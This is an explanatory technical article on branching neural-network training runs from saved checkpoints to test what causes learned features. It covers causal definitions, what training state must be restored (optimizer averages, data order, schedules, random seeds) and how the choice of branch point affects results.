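# Branching training runs from saved checkpoints to test what causes learned features

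## What is a branching experiment on a training run?

A branching experiment tests what causes a neural network to acquire a particular feature or behaviour during training. Researchers save the state of a partly trained network, copy it, train the copies further under conditions that differ in one chosen respect, and compare what the copies have learned. If only the copies trained on a certain kind of document end up with a feature, those documents probably contributed to it. Determining how much they contributed, and for which training runs this holds, takes more care.

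### Training steps, checkpoints and features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of texts, computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted them, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With $W$ for the weights, the basic form of the step that Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, set out is

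$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla L(W_{t-1}, B_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the move. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses. In practice most large models train with a more elaborate rule such as AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Those averages, with their step counters, make up the optimizer state.

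Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a huge and varied collection of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase afterwards, on data chosen to give the model a particular skill or manner. The research group EleutherAI pretrained each of its open Pythia models for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens in each batch.

A checkpoint is the saved state of a model at one training step. It may hold the weights alone or the optimizer state as well. Researchers still use the checkpoints of Pythia, a set of open models from 2023. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) analyzes 27 of them, from step 0 to step 143,000. It also analyzes checkpoints of OLMo 3, a newer open model whose first training stage runs to step 1,413,814.

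Researchers often look for features in a checkpoint. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that they can read from the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) and that may affect its output. For example, a feature could be whether an opened bracket has yet to be closed.

### The experiment in order

The experimenter picks a checkpoint from a training run, called the parent run. The step of that checkpoint is the branch point. The experimenter copies the checkpoint and continues training from each copy as a separate branch. Treated branches include the change under test, such as removing some documents, using a different loss, or raising the learning rate, and control branches don't. All branches run for the same number of steps, and the experimenter then applies the same measurement to each.

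Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, give a formal procedure for experiments that change the pretraining data. They assume access to checkpoints with optimizer states and to the ordered data between consecutive checkpoints. The experimenter selects the test items on which the model shows the behaviour at a given checkpoint, then searches the data it trained on since the previous checkpoint for documents that might explain the behaviour. The experimenter edits those documents and retrains from the previous checkpoint on the edited stretch of data. The result, called a counterfactual checkpoint, is scored against the original using one metric.

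Ma (2026) ran a small, clean branching experiment in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*. In its toy task, a model reads a string of 11 bits and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. Ma took 25 models trained on 64 examples and continued each under different data. One branch received strings it had never trained on, another received an equal number of repeats of the old ones, and a control branch received nothing extra. All trained for 800 updates with the same learning rate and the same random numbers for drawing batches. Because the first two branches received the same amount of added data, a difference between them cannot come from the size of the dataset. Small additions of new strings made the model's answers split into more independent patterns, while large ones brought them back together around the correct rule.

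As in medicine, the effect being estimated depends on the choice of comparison. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a guide for epidemiologists, points out that comparing a new drug with a placebo estimates a different effect from comparing it with an older drug. In training, the equivalent of a placebo is a branch with a change of the same size and kind that should not affect the outcome, such as removing random documents.

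Changing only one thing is also difficult in practice. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an experiment that mixed a network's internal representations across the examples in a batch during training. The paper says the mixing may also have altered the gradients and AdamW's running averages, which were not measured, and it calls its evidence "interventional" rather than "causal". Editing the training data avoids this problem, but deleting a document also removes everything else the model would have learned from it.

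### Two kinds of effect

It helps to treat a stretch of training as a function. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this for image networks, writing training from step $s$ to step $t$ as a function that takes the weights at $s$ and a sample of randomness and returns the weights at $t$. Branching needs a few more of the inputs in the open:

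$$W_T = \mathcal{A}^{k \to T}(W_k, O_k;\ D, L, h, u)$$

Here $W_k$ and $O_k$ are the weights and optimizer state at the branch point $k$, $D$ is the remaining data, $L$ is the loss, $h$ is the hyperparameters, and $u$ is the training noise. The noise is everything random from $k$ onwards: the order of the data, any random dropping of units, and hardware rounding. A seed is a number that fixes one of these random choices. $W_T$ stays the same if everything on the right-hand side stays the same.

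In its language-model experiments, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws a new $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged by resuming each branch from the saved weights and optimizer averages, then training it on the same remaining text in a different order. The text is shuffled so that parent and branch have trained on the same data at every measurement.

Now let $F$ be the measurement and $D'$ the altered data. The effect of the change under one particular draw of noise is

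$$\delta(u) = F\big(\mathcal{A}^{k \to T}(W_k, O_k; D', L, h, u)\big) - F\big(\mathcal{A}^{k \to T}(W_k, O_k; D, L, h, u)\big)$$

and the average effect is the mean of this over many draws, $\bar\delta = \mathbb{E}_u\, \delta(u)$.

The single-draw effect $\delta(u)$ is the difference those documents made to one particular run, which is what someone investigating an odd trait in an existing model wants to know. The average $\bar\delta$ is the effect such documents tend to have on a model at this stage, which is more useful to a developer planning the next run. The average can be zero even when every run changed, for example if a change raises a score by ten points under half the draws and lowers it by ten under the other half.

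Branching is attractive mainly because it can measure the effect of a change on a single run, by training the same checkpoint both with and without the change. In medicine, a patient either takes a drug or does not, and Höfler concludes that, with rare exceptions, one can only estimate average effects over many people. Measuring the effect on a single run requires both branches to share $u$. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, checked this by running control branches twice from the same seed and requiring the weights, optimizer states and outputs to match bit for bit. Deleting a document from the training data shifts everything after it into different batches, so replacing it in place with another of equal length is better because it keeps the two branches aligned.

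In Truong's experiment, a single pair of branches gave a good estimate of a checkpoint's average response over a short continuation but a poor one over a longer continuation. The networks were one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, and the treatment tripled the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps. Truong continued 114 checkpoints, each with three pairs of branches. The two branches in a pair shared the same noise, which differed between pairs. After 500 steps, 93% of the variation in the measured effect was between checkpoints and 7% was between pairs at the same checkpoint. The share between checkpoints fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. The experiment covered one tiny network and one kind of treatment, so I would not apply the step counts to a large language model. The downward trend seems likely to hold, though, because noise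 has more time to accumulate in a longer branch.

A single pair still gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average effect, as *TRAP* (2026) notes for pairs of models trained with and without a given example. Sharing $u$ within pairs doesn't change the average effect, but it usually makes the estimate less noisy, because random variation that affects both branches the same way cancels in the difference.

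Both definitions also hold the checkpoint fixed. Lesci and colleagues observe that averaging over initial weights and data order measures a property of the architecture rather than of a specific model. Averaging over $u$ after a branch point falls between the two, because it averages over continuations of one partly trained model that share the same training up to the checkpoint.

### What branching adds to a series of checkpoints

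An approach that needs less compute is to track features across the checkpoints of a single run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this longitudinal analysis and credits public suites such as Pythia with making it possible. It is good at showing when a feature forms and what else forms around the same time, but much weaker at showing why. Between step 10,000 and step 20,000, the model trains on more data, its weights move, the learning rate probably changes on schedule, and hundreds of other features may form. These changes happen together, so any of them could have caused a feature that appears at step 15,000.

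Statistics can remove part of the problem. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) does not count checkpoints from one run as independent observations, and it subtracts the trend over time from two quantities before correlating them. Subtracting the trend corrects for two curves that merely rise together, but it would not remove the effect of a hidden third factor that changes both at one moment.

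Researchers can estimate causal effects from saved checkpoints alone if they make stronger assumptions, as Lesci and colleagues did for memorisation in Pythia. They measured how much the model's predictions improved on a batch after it trained on that batch, then subtracted the improvement on held-out texts over the same period. If the log-probability of the trained texts rises by 5 and that of the held-out texts by 3, the estimate of memorisation is 2. This is a causal effect only if the model would have improved equally on both groups of texts without training on either, and if training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are plausible here. They mainly found that larger models memorise more strongly and for longer, and the smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorisation.

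The method works because texts the model has not trained on serve as a comparison group within the run. A feature of the whole model has no such group, because there is only one model and it either has the feature or lacks it. The comparison has to come from a second model that differs only in the suspected cause. A control branch serves as this second model because it shares the treated branch's history before the split and has trained for the same number of steps.

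### Contributing, necessary and sufficient causes

"These documents caused the feature" can mean several things. A factor is a **contributing cause** if changing it changes the outcome in at least some draws of the noise. It is a **necessary cause** if the feature does not form without it, and a **sufficient cause** if adding it makes the feature form in a run that would otherwise lack it. All three depend on the checkpoint, the other data used after it and the number of further training steps. For example, code data might be necessary for a feature to form within 10,000 steps but not within 100,000.

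Most causes in training will be contributing ones. As Nadkarni and colleagues use the term, an edited property can have a causal effect on a behaviour without being its sole cause, and the behaviour need not vanish after the edit. Epidemiologists have thought this way since Kenneth Rothman's work of 1976. *Educational note*, a teaching article on types of causes, summarises his account, in which a disease arises from sets of component causes. The causes in a set are sufficient only together, and one factor can belong to several sets. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of a lamp that shines because of the bulb, wire, switch, grid and power source. Each of the five is fully a cause, although none would be enough alone.

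Rothman's picture implies that deleting one data source at a time can miss causes. Suppose a model could learn some fact equally well from encyclopedias or from textbooks. Neither source is necessary, so removing just one changes nothing. Only a branch without both would reveal that they matter. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes the counterfactual approach, which addresses "what if?", from the sufficient-cause approach, which explains why the effect happens. One branching experiment answers one what-if question, so explaining why the effect happens requires combining results from several.

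Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. In training, the probability of necessity is the share of runs with both the factor and the feature that would not have formed the feature without the factor. The probability of sufficiency is the share of runs with neither that would have formed the feature with the factor. A third quantity, which covers both, is the probability that a run would form the feature with the factor but not without it.

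Ordinary experiments can only bound the share of cases in which the factor made the difference, because nobody observes the same case both with and without it. Suppose a feature forms in 60% of branches with the factor and in 30% of those without. Tian and Pearl's bounds put that share between 30% and 60%. The lower figure is right only if the factor never prevents the feature, an assumption they call monotonicity. Pairs of branches with shared noise show the same case both ways, so one can count the pairs in which the feature formed in only one branch.

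### An invented example

Suppose researchers save a checkpoint of an imaginary language model at step 20,000. A simple classifier reading the model's activations predicts whether a bracket is still open with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect that the model learns this feature from code. From the checkpoint, three control branches train for 10,000 more steps on the original data. Three treated branches train for the same number of steps on that data with every piece of code replaced, in place, by ordinary prose of equal length. Each control branch shares a seed with one treated branch, and repeating a branch with the same seed gives identical results. A branch counts as having the feature if the classifier reaches 80% accuracy.

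| Seed | Control (code kept) | Treated (code replaced) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 70 | −18 |
| 2 | 92 | 91 | −1 |
| 3 | 84 | 61 | −23 |
| Mean | 88 | 74 | −14 |

Under seed 1, the replacement lowered the score by 18 points. That is the effect in that run, with no sampling error in it. The average effect is another matter. The best estimate is −14, but with three differences this uneven a standard 95% interval runs from about −43 to +15, so these six branches do not even settle the sign of the average. (How many would is a calculation for later.)

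Under seed 2, the feature formed without code after step 20,000, so code after that step was not necessary in every run. Under seeds 1 and 3, the model passed 80% with code but not without it, so code was both necessary and sufficient in those two runs, given this checkpoint and the rest of the data. These results give no evidence that code would be sufficient without the prose. They also don't show that a model can learn about brackets without ever training on code, because the parent run had already trained on code for 20,000 steps.

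It is also too early to attribute the drop to code itself, even under seed 1. Training can be sensitive to small disturbances, and replacing the same number of random documents might have caused the same 18-point drop. Three placebo branches with random documents replaced would test that. All six branches also share one parent, so a parent with different initial weights could give a different result, and adding more branches from this checkpoint would not reveal this.

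## What must be restored before a branch continues the same run?

The bracket example depends on a control branch continuing exactly as the parent would have. The branch will do this only if it starts with everything that determined the parent's next step, which includes more than the weights.

Stopping and restarting a run doesn't change its result if every part of the training state is restored. In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, Mitra (2026) studied training that pauses on a known schedule, as on a satellite that loses solar power in the Earth's shadow. A small GPT-2-style language model that resumed with its full optimizer state and the right learning rate matched uninterrupted training exactly. An image network did slightly worse, at 87.3% accuracy against 88.1%, because its program reshuffled the images at every restart. Reshuffling halfway through a dataset repeats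 some images early and postpones others. Mitra attributes the lower accuracy to noise from the data order, but accuracies varied by only 0.1 to 0.35 points across three seeds, so the restarts may have actually hurt training.

### The training state, piece by piece

Even the weights can lose precision when they are saved. Training programs usually do most of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keep a separate 32-bit copy of the weights, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight. Public releases often contain only a 16-bit version. The common bfloat16 format keeps two or three significant digits, so a branch from such a release starts with only approximately the parent's weights.

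AdamW's optimizer state contains two averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Together they take up twice as much space as the weights, so developers have a reason to leave them out of published checkpoints. A branch that starts without them takes steps of the wrong size at first.

The learning rate usually rises during an initial warmup and falls later, so a branch must also restore its position in this schedule. Otherwise, it may start a new warmup or train at the wrong rate throughout. An earlier draft of Mitra's work reported that a special method of resuming recovered 60–82% of the accuracy lost to interruptions, but in the comparison runs the learning rate had kept falling while the machine was idle. The method had no advantage over runs whose schedules counted only active training time.

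The branch also needs the parent's position in the data and the order of the remaining data. If the loader (the program that feeds text to the model) restarts from the beginning, the branch repeats documents that the parent has already trained on. Saving a document number is often not enough, because loaders cut long documents into pieces, pack short ones together to fill a fixed length, and hold some back for shuffling. The next batch then depends on partly filled packs as well as the position in the data. Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZEPHON* that two packers with different amounts of free space may never synchronize again, even on identical input. Their loader saves pointers to the documents still in the pipeline. On restart, it processes those documents again and drops whatever the model has already received.

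Packing also matters when the data is edited. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes branches of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, one of which trained on text with every "Okay" changed to "Chicken". The experimenters kept the data order and seed fixed across branches, but they edited the text before splitting it into tokens, joining the documents, and cutting them into windows of 8,192 tokens. If the new word takes a different number of tokens from the old one, later windows begin in slightly different places. To keep two branches aligned, a replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original.

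Random-number generators control shuffling and, in models that use it, dropout (randomly switching off units during training). A generator has an internal state that advances with every draw. A branch that loses this state gets different noise than its parent, and two branches with different states no longer share $u$. Even correctly restored generators can end up in different states if the treatment makes one branch draw more numbers than the other. Böther and colleagues avoid a shared generator and compute the seed for each small batch from its contents. For branching, a seed computed from the step number would be safer, because editing a document could not change it.

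A branch that trains in the float16 format must also restore the loss scaler. Small gradients round to zero in float16, so the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divides the gradients by it afterwards. When a gradient overflows, the scaler lowers the factor and the program skips that update. A branch that restarts the scaler at its default value may skip several updates while the factor comes down, missing batches that the parent learned from. Models trained in bfloat16 generally need no scaler, because that format covers a much wider range of sizes.

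All of these pieces have to come from the same step. Han and Qu (2026), in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, describe a mismatch in a small model of a physical system. The training program saved a table of the model's internal states for its data sequences, computed with the final weights, and then reloaded earlier weights that had scored better. The stored states seemed to differ from those the model computed afresh. Restoring the final weights removed 90–91% of the difference. Han and Qu had only two runs on one toy task, so the percentage means little elsewhere, but many training programs reload the "best" weights automatically and could create the same mismatch.

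### The cost of resetting Adam

The arithmetic of Adam shows what goes wrong when a branch starts without the averages. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, set out the version in PyTorch, the most widely used training library. For a single weight with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, the two averages are

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

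and, leaving weight decay aside, the weight moves by

$$\Delta W_t = -\eta\, \frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)} + \varepsilon}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly older values lose weight in the averages, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The divisions by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ are the bias correction, which compensates for starting the averages at zero.

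Suppose a branch resets both averages and the step counter. At its first step, $m_1 = (1-\beta_1) g_1$ and $v_1 = (1-\beta_2) g_1^2$. The bias correction cancels both constants, which leaves

$$\Delta W_1 \approx -\eta\, \frac{g_1}{|g_1|} = \pm\eta$$

Every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, unless the gradient is as tiny as $\varepsilon$.

With restored averages, the step is much smaller because successive gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose the gradients at different steps are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean $\mu = 0.1\sigma$. After a long run with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the variance of $m$ is $\sigma^2(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1) = \sigma^2/19$, so the root-mean-square size of $m$ is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.053}\,\sigma \approx 0.25\sigma$. Since $\sqrt{v}$ is close to $\sigma$, the typical step is about $0.25\eta$, a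 quarter of the step after a reset.

The reset branch moves four times as far as the branch with restored averages, but the extra movement is noise. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, the average movement in the helpful direction is about $0.08\eta$ after the reset and $0.10\eta$ with restored averages.

A partial reset can be worse than a full one. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) analyzes this for weights that a training program removes and later puts back. If their averages restart at zero but the step counter doesn't, the bias correction is missing and the first update can be very large. Resetting the counter as well limits the first step to the learning rate. The size of the error depends on $\beta_2$. The Olmo 3 branches used 0.95, while PyTorch's default is 0.999. Under the same assumptions as before, the typical first step, as a multiple of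 the learning rate, comes to:

| What the branch starts with | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and counter restored | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Averages and counter reset | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Averages reset, counter kept | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Averages kept, counter reset | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The disturbance from a full reset fades quickly at first. Kosson and colleagues show mathematically that, for gradients with zero mean, the bias correction enlarges the gradient average by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\beta_1^t)/(1-\beta_1^t)}$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this factor is 4.4 at the first step, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.1 at the twentieth. The average of squared gradients takes longer to settle, roughly $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, which is 20 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 1,000 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

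It is less certain whether a reset has a lasting effect. In Mitra's language-model runs, discarding the optimizer state raised the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 0.76 when interruptions were short and frequent, from 24.9 to 25.6, or about 0.03 in loss. When interruptions were long, perplexity rose by 0.32. These increases occurred even though each restart included a warmup. But these runs lost their state at every interruption, so a single reset at a branch point should have a smaller effect. Saving part of the state helped only a little. In the short-interruption runs, a decayed copy of the gradient average recovered 21% of the lost performance on average, and it made the result worse in one of five seeds.

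Branches being compared must be handled alike except for the treatment. If control and treated branches all start with a reset Adam, the reset alone cannot favour one group. A short warmup limits the early noise in all of them. Resetting only the treated branch and using the parent's own later checkpoint as its control is a dangerous shortcut, because the comparison then mixes the effect of the treatment with that of the reset. Adding a control branch with the same reset separates the two effects. The difference between this control and the parent measures the effect of the reset, and the difference between the control and the treated branch measures the effect of the treatment.

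Restored optimizer averages can also be wrong for a treated branch. *COPUS* (2026) reports loss spikes lasting a few steps when a run increases its batch size and raises its learning rate to match, because Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflects gradients from before the change. The first few measurements after a hyperparameter change may therefore show this adjustment rather than the lasting effect.

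### When branches stop at different points of the schedule

The learning rate can bias a comparison even if every branch correctly restores its position in the schedule. The loss drops sharply as the rate decays towards the end of training, so a branch that has finished the decay looks better than one that has not.

A parent run might last 100,000 steps, with a cosine schedule that smoothly lowers the learning rate from its peak to 10% of the peak. A control branch that continues this schedule from step 50,000 to step 60,000 ends at about 41% of the peak. If the experimenter gives the treated branch its own schedule, ending at step 60,000, that branch ends at 10%. The treated branch would probably have the lower loss even if the treatment did nothing.

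*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that the best model at any given step came from the cosine schedule that ended at that step, and that a longer schedule understated how good the model could be at that step. Extending a finished run also worked badly. The model made little further progress at the low final learning rate, and raising the rate again caused a spike in the loss from which training recovered slowly.

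The study's alternative is a constant learning rate followed by a short final decay, or cooldown. In a 210-million-weight model, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched a well-tuned cosine schedule. In a 200,000-step run, a 10,000-step cooldown almost matched it. Because the rate is the same at every checkpoint in the constant phase, branches can start from any of them without a jump in the rate, and each can finish with an identical cooldown. Developers have since adopted the schedule more widely. Böther and colleagues, for instance, use it in their 2026 tests.

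The cooldown is itself training, though, and some of the study's benchmark scores rose noticeably when it began. A feature that is weak in two branches before the cooldown may be strong in both afterwards, or in only one. Measuring at several points along a branch therefore means either accepting models that have not cooled down or running a separate cooldown from each point. The three Olmo 3 branches were measured without a full cooldown. Each covered the first tenth of a planned decay, so the learning rate fell by a tenth in each. The branches are therefore comparable with one another, but they do not represent models that have finished training.

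### Why identical settings can still diverge

Two runs with the same weights, data and seeds can diverge because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each result is rounded back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and some operations add the threads' results in the order they finish, which can vary between runs.

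*DASH* (2026) repeated the same gradient calculation ten times for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. With ordinary GPU routines, the gradients differed by about 0.0001 in absolute terms. With deterministic routines, which fix the order of the sums, all ten results matched bit for bit. Small differences like these can grow as training continues. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which trains language models with one-bit weights, repeated runs of one configuration differed in final loss by up to about 0.02, even with a fixed seed. In some unstable configurations, rounding alone could determine whether a run stalled.

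The number of GPUs also matters because it changes how the program groups the numbers in each sum, and it can change which examples go into each batch. Böther and colleagues resumed training a 1-billion-weight model on different numbers of GPUs after a fault. The loss curves separated with a standard data loader, which gave each setup different batches, but overlapped with their own loader, which kept the batches identical. They caution that overlapping curves don't guarantee identical weights, because changing the GPU layout can still change the rounding.

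Training can be repeated exactly, but it runs slower. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that replaces operations with fixed-order versions and stops with an error if none exists. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), this mode guarantees identical results only within one software release on one platform. The slowdown depends on how much of the program needs changing. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) puts it at 20–30% for the global mode, but only about 1% for replacing the one nondeterministic operation in a small network.

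Larger projects now manage it too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as deterministic from end to end. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reproduces every step of a 1-billion-weight model's pretraining bit for bit on different kinds of hardware, including ordinary processors and consumer GPUs, but its main matrix multiplications run several times slower than the standard ones. A branching experiment seldom needs reproducibility across hardware, since the experimenter can run all the branches on one type of machine with the same GPU layout and software.

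### Testing a replay

The practical test of a restoration is to resume from a checkpoint on the original data and compare the result with the parent's next saved checkpoint. Hashes make an exact comparison easy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. The medical study compared hashes of the final weights from independent runs, and Böther and colleagues hashed the batches. A branching experiment should hash the weights, the batches and the optimizer state.

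If the hashes don't match, the step where the loss first goes wrong helps locate the fault. The loss on the first batch depends on the weights, the batch and any dropout, so a wrong value points to one of these. If the first loss is right and the second is wrong, the fault is more likely in the optimizer's averages, the step counter or the learning rate.

Shortcuts that would be harmless in exact arithmetic can also spoil a replay. *ZOCHECK* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a fine-tuning method that shifts all the weights one way, then the other, then back, before each update. The shifts should cancel, but rounding leaves an error. When a replay skipped them, the recovered weights drifted further from the real ones at every measurement from 200 to 800 steps. Repeating every operation in order recovered the weights bit for bit. Because the method needs no gradients, it can rebuild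 a step from a seed and a few numbers. Ordinary training can't use such a compact log, but the order of operations matters there too.

Two replays can have matching hashes even if neither follows the parent, because both could lack the same component. The test therefore has to include a later checkpoint from the parent. Two replays still help when the hardware rules out exact matches. If each ends about as far from the parent as from the other replay, rounding could explain the differences. If the replays end close together but far from the parent, the restored state is probably missing something.

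### Which models allow a full restoration

Few model families come with everything a branch needs. Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, which has the optimizer states and ordered data that their procedure requires. They also used replay to fill gaps between the published checkpoints. For the 7-billion-weight model, they resumed from steps 2,000 and 3,000 and saved new checkpoints 150 steps later. They retrained the 1-billion-weight model from scratch for 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 500. Repeated runs still did not match exactly, which they attribute to spreading the work across GPUs, so they trained several branches under each condition.

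*OPEN-1B* is the most thoroughly documented option at its size, with the complete pretraining data, checkpoints every 100 steps and a program for re-running any stretch of training. The order of Pythia's training data is also public, but its standard downloads contain only the weights. Anyone branching from Pythia needs to look for checkpoints in the original training format and check that they include Adam's averages.

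When only the weights are public, branches can still be compared fairly by starting each one with a fresh optimizer and a short warmup. The results then show how the treatment affects the model after a restart, which may differ from its effect in the parent run.

Researchers can also approximate the averages by running training batches through the model with the learning rate set to zero, so that Adam updates its averages while the weights stay fixed. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, about 60 steps replace 95% of the old average. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it takes about 3,000. If the data order is known, the best batches to use are those just before the checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because the parent's weights were changing from step to step. For a small model, it may be simpler to train a new parent and save its full state.

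### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Once the treated branch's weights differ from the control's, it generates different answers. The two branches then train on different data, so experimenters can't hold the data order fixed.

The experimenter can still hold the prompts, their order, the scoring method and the sampling seeds fixed, but a branch in reinforcement learning has to restore more than one in pretraining. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that supervises reinforcement learning and sometimes changes the training settings partway through a run. When a change requires a restart, the system restores the weights and optimizer, along with the state of the training program, answer generation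 and data consumption. If a checkpoint is saved while some answers are half-finished, every branch should either resume those answers or discard them. The developers judge each change partly by comparing training before and after it. This is reasonable for steering a run, but without a control branch it can't separate the effect of the change from that of further training.

Sampling is repeatable under strict conditions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the same model and input gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU model, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs stayed the same. Results can also depend on how many answers are processed together, and this number keeps changing because answers finish at different times. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the apparent randomness in model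 outputs to this effect, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Its routines made results independent of batch size, but an early version reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The company and the slime project then together made whole reinforcement-learning runs reproducible.

In reinforcement learning, rewards and answers change as the model learns, which changes the size of the gradients. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) found that these shifts can make Adam's updates too large, and got better results in games by resetting Adam's step counter at regular points. If the parent run resets its counter this way, its branches must do so at the same steps.

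Reproducible sampling lets an experimenter repeat a branch exactly, but it does not keep different branches on the same data. Control and treated branches that share seeds may produce many of the same answers at first. But once one word of an answer differs, the rest usually does too, so the benefit of sharing $u$ fades faster than in pretraining.

The diverging data are part of the treatment's effect. If a new reward makes a model write longer answers, and training on longer answers then produces some feature, the reward caused the feature. The experimenter can record one set of answers and train both branches on it to find out how much of the effect passes through the answers. But at least one branch then learns from text it would not have written, which changes the training method, so the result can't simply be subtracted from the full effect.

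## How does the choice of branch point change the answer?

A branch measures the effect of a change made at only one point in training, even if the checkpoint is restored perfectly. Removing code from the training data at step 1,000 is a different treatment from removing it at step 100,000, because the earlier model has learned less and has more training ahead of it. The branch point also affects how far two branches drift apart by chance.

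### Instability analysis

Frankle and colleagues developed instability analysis to find out when training noise stops affecting which kind of solution an image network reaches. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network to step $k$ and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, with a different data order and different random alterations of the images.
3. Mix the two final sets of weights in 30 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measure the error of each mixture.
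4. Take the highest error found and subtract the average error of the two trained networks.

The result is the barrier between the two networks:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_T^1 + (1-\alpha) W_T^2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W_T^1) + \mathcal{E}(W_T^2)\big)$$

If the two networks misclassify 8% and 10% of images and the worst mixture misclassifies 35%, the barrier is 26 percentage points. Other researchers use loss instead of error. A barrier near zero means both copies ended in the same low-error region, often called a basin. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if its barrier, averaged over nine combinations of initial weights and data orders, was below 2 points.

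Only the smallest network was stable from the start. For the others, the worst mixtures of copies separated at step 0 did no better than random guessing, but stability still came early in training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps (3% of training) and VGG-16 after 1,000 steps (1.5%). On ImageNet, a much larger collection, ResNet-50 became stable after 20% of training and Inception-v3 after 16%. These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branch point tried.

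In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the shorter training left after a later branch point does not explain the smaller barrier. Copies made later have fewer steps in which to separate, which could shrink the barrier even if the network were no more stable. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule at each branch point and trained every copy for the full number of steps. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without the restart.

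The percentages apply to particular training recipes. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained copies of a one-hidden-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. With Adam at a high learning rate, the test barrier was 2.9 points, and warmup reduced it to 0.2. In an eight-layer linear network at a moderate learning rate, ordinary gradient descent with momentum gave a barrier below 0.1, while Adam gave 74. A stability point from an image network trained without AdamW is therefore a poor guide to language models.

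### A single changed weight

Instability analysis changes the noise at every step after the branch point, so it can't show how small a disturbance can separate two copies. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to step $t$, copied it, and made one small random change to the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies with the same noise, using identical batches and deterministic arithmetic. Without the added change, the two copies finished identical.

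At the start of training, changing a single weight in ResNet-20 was enough to produce a barrier. The change was smaller than the differences that hardware rounding causes. This sensitivity dropped sharply within the first 0.5% of training (about 125 of 25,000 steps), well inside the learning-rate warmup. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

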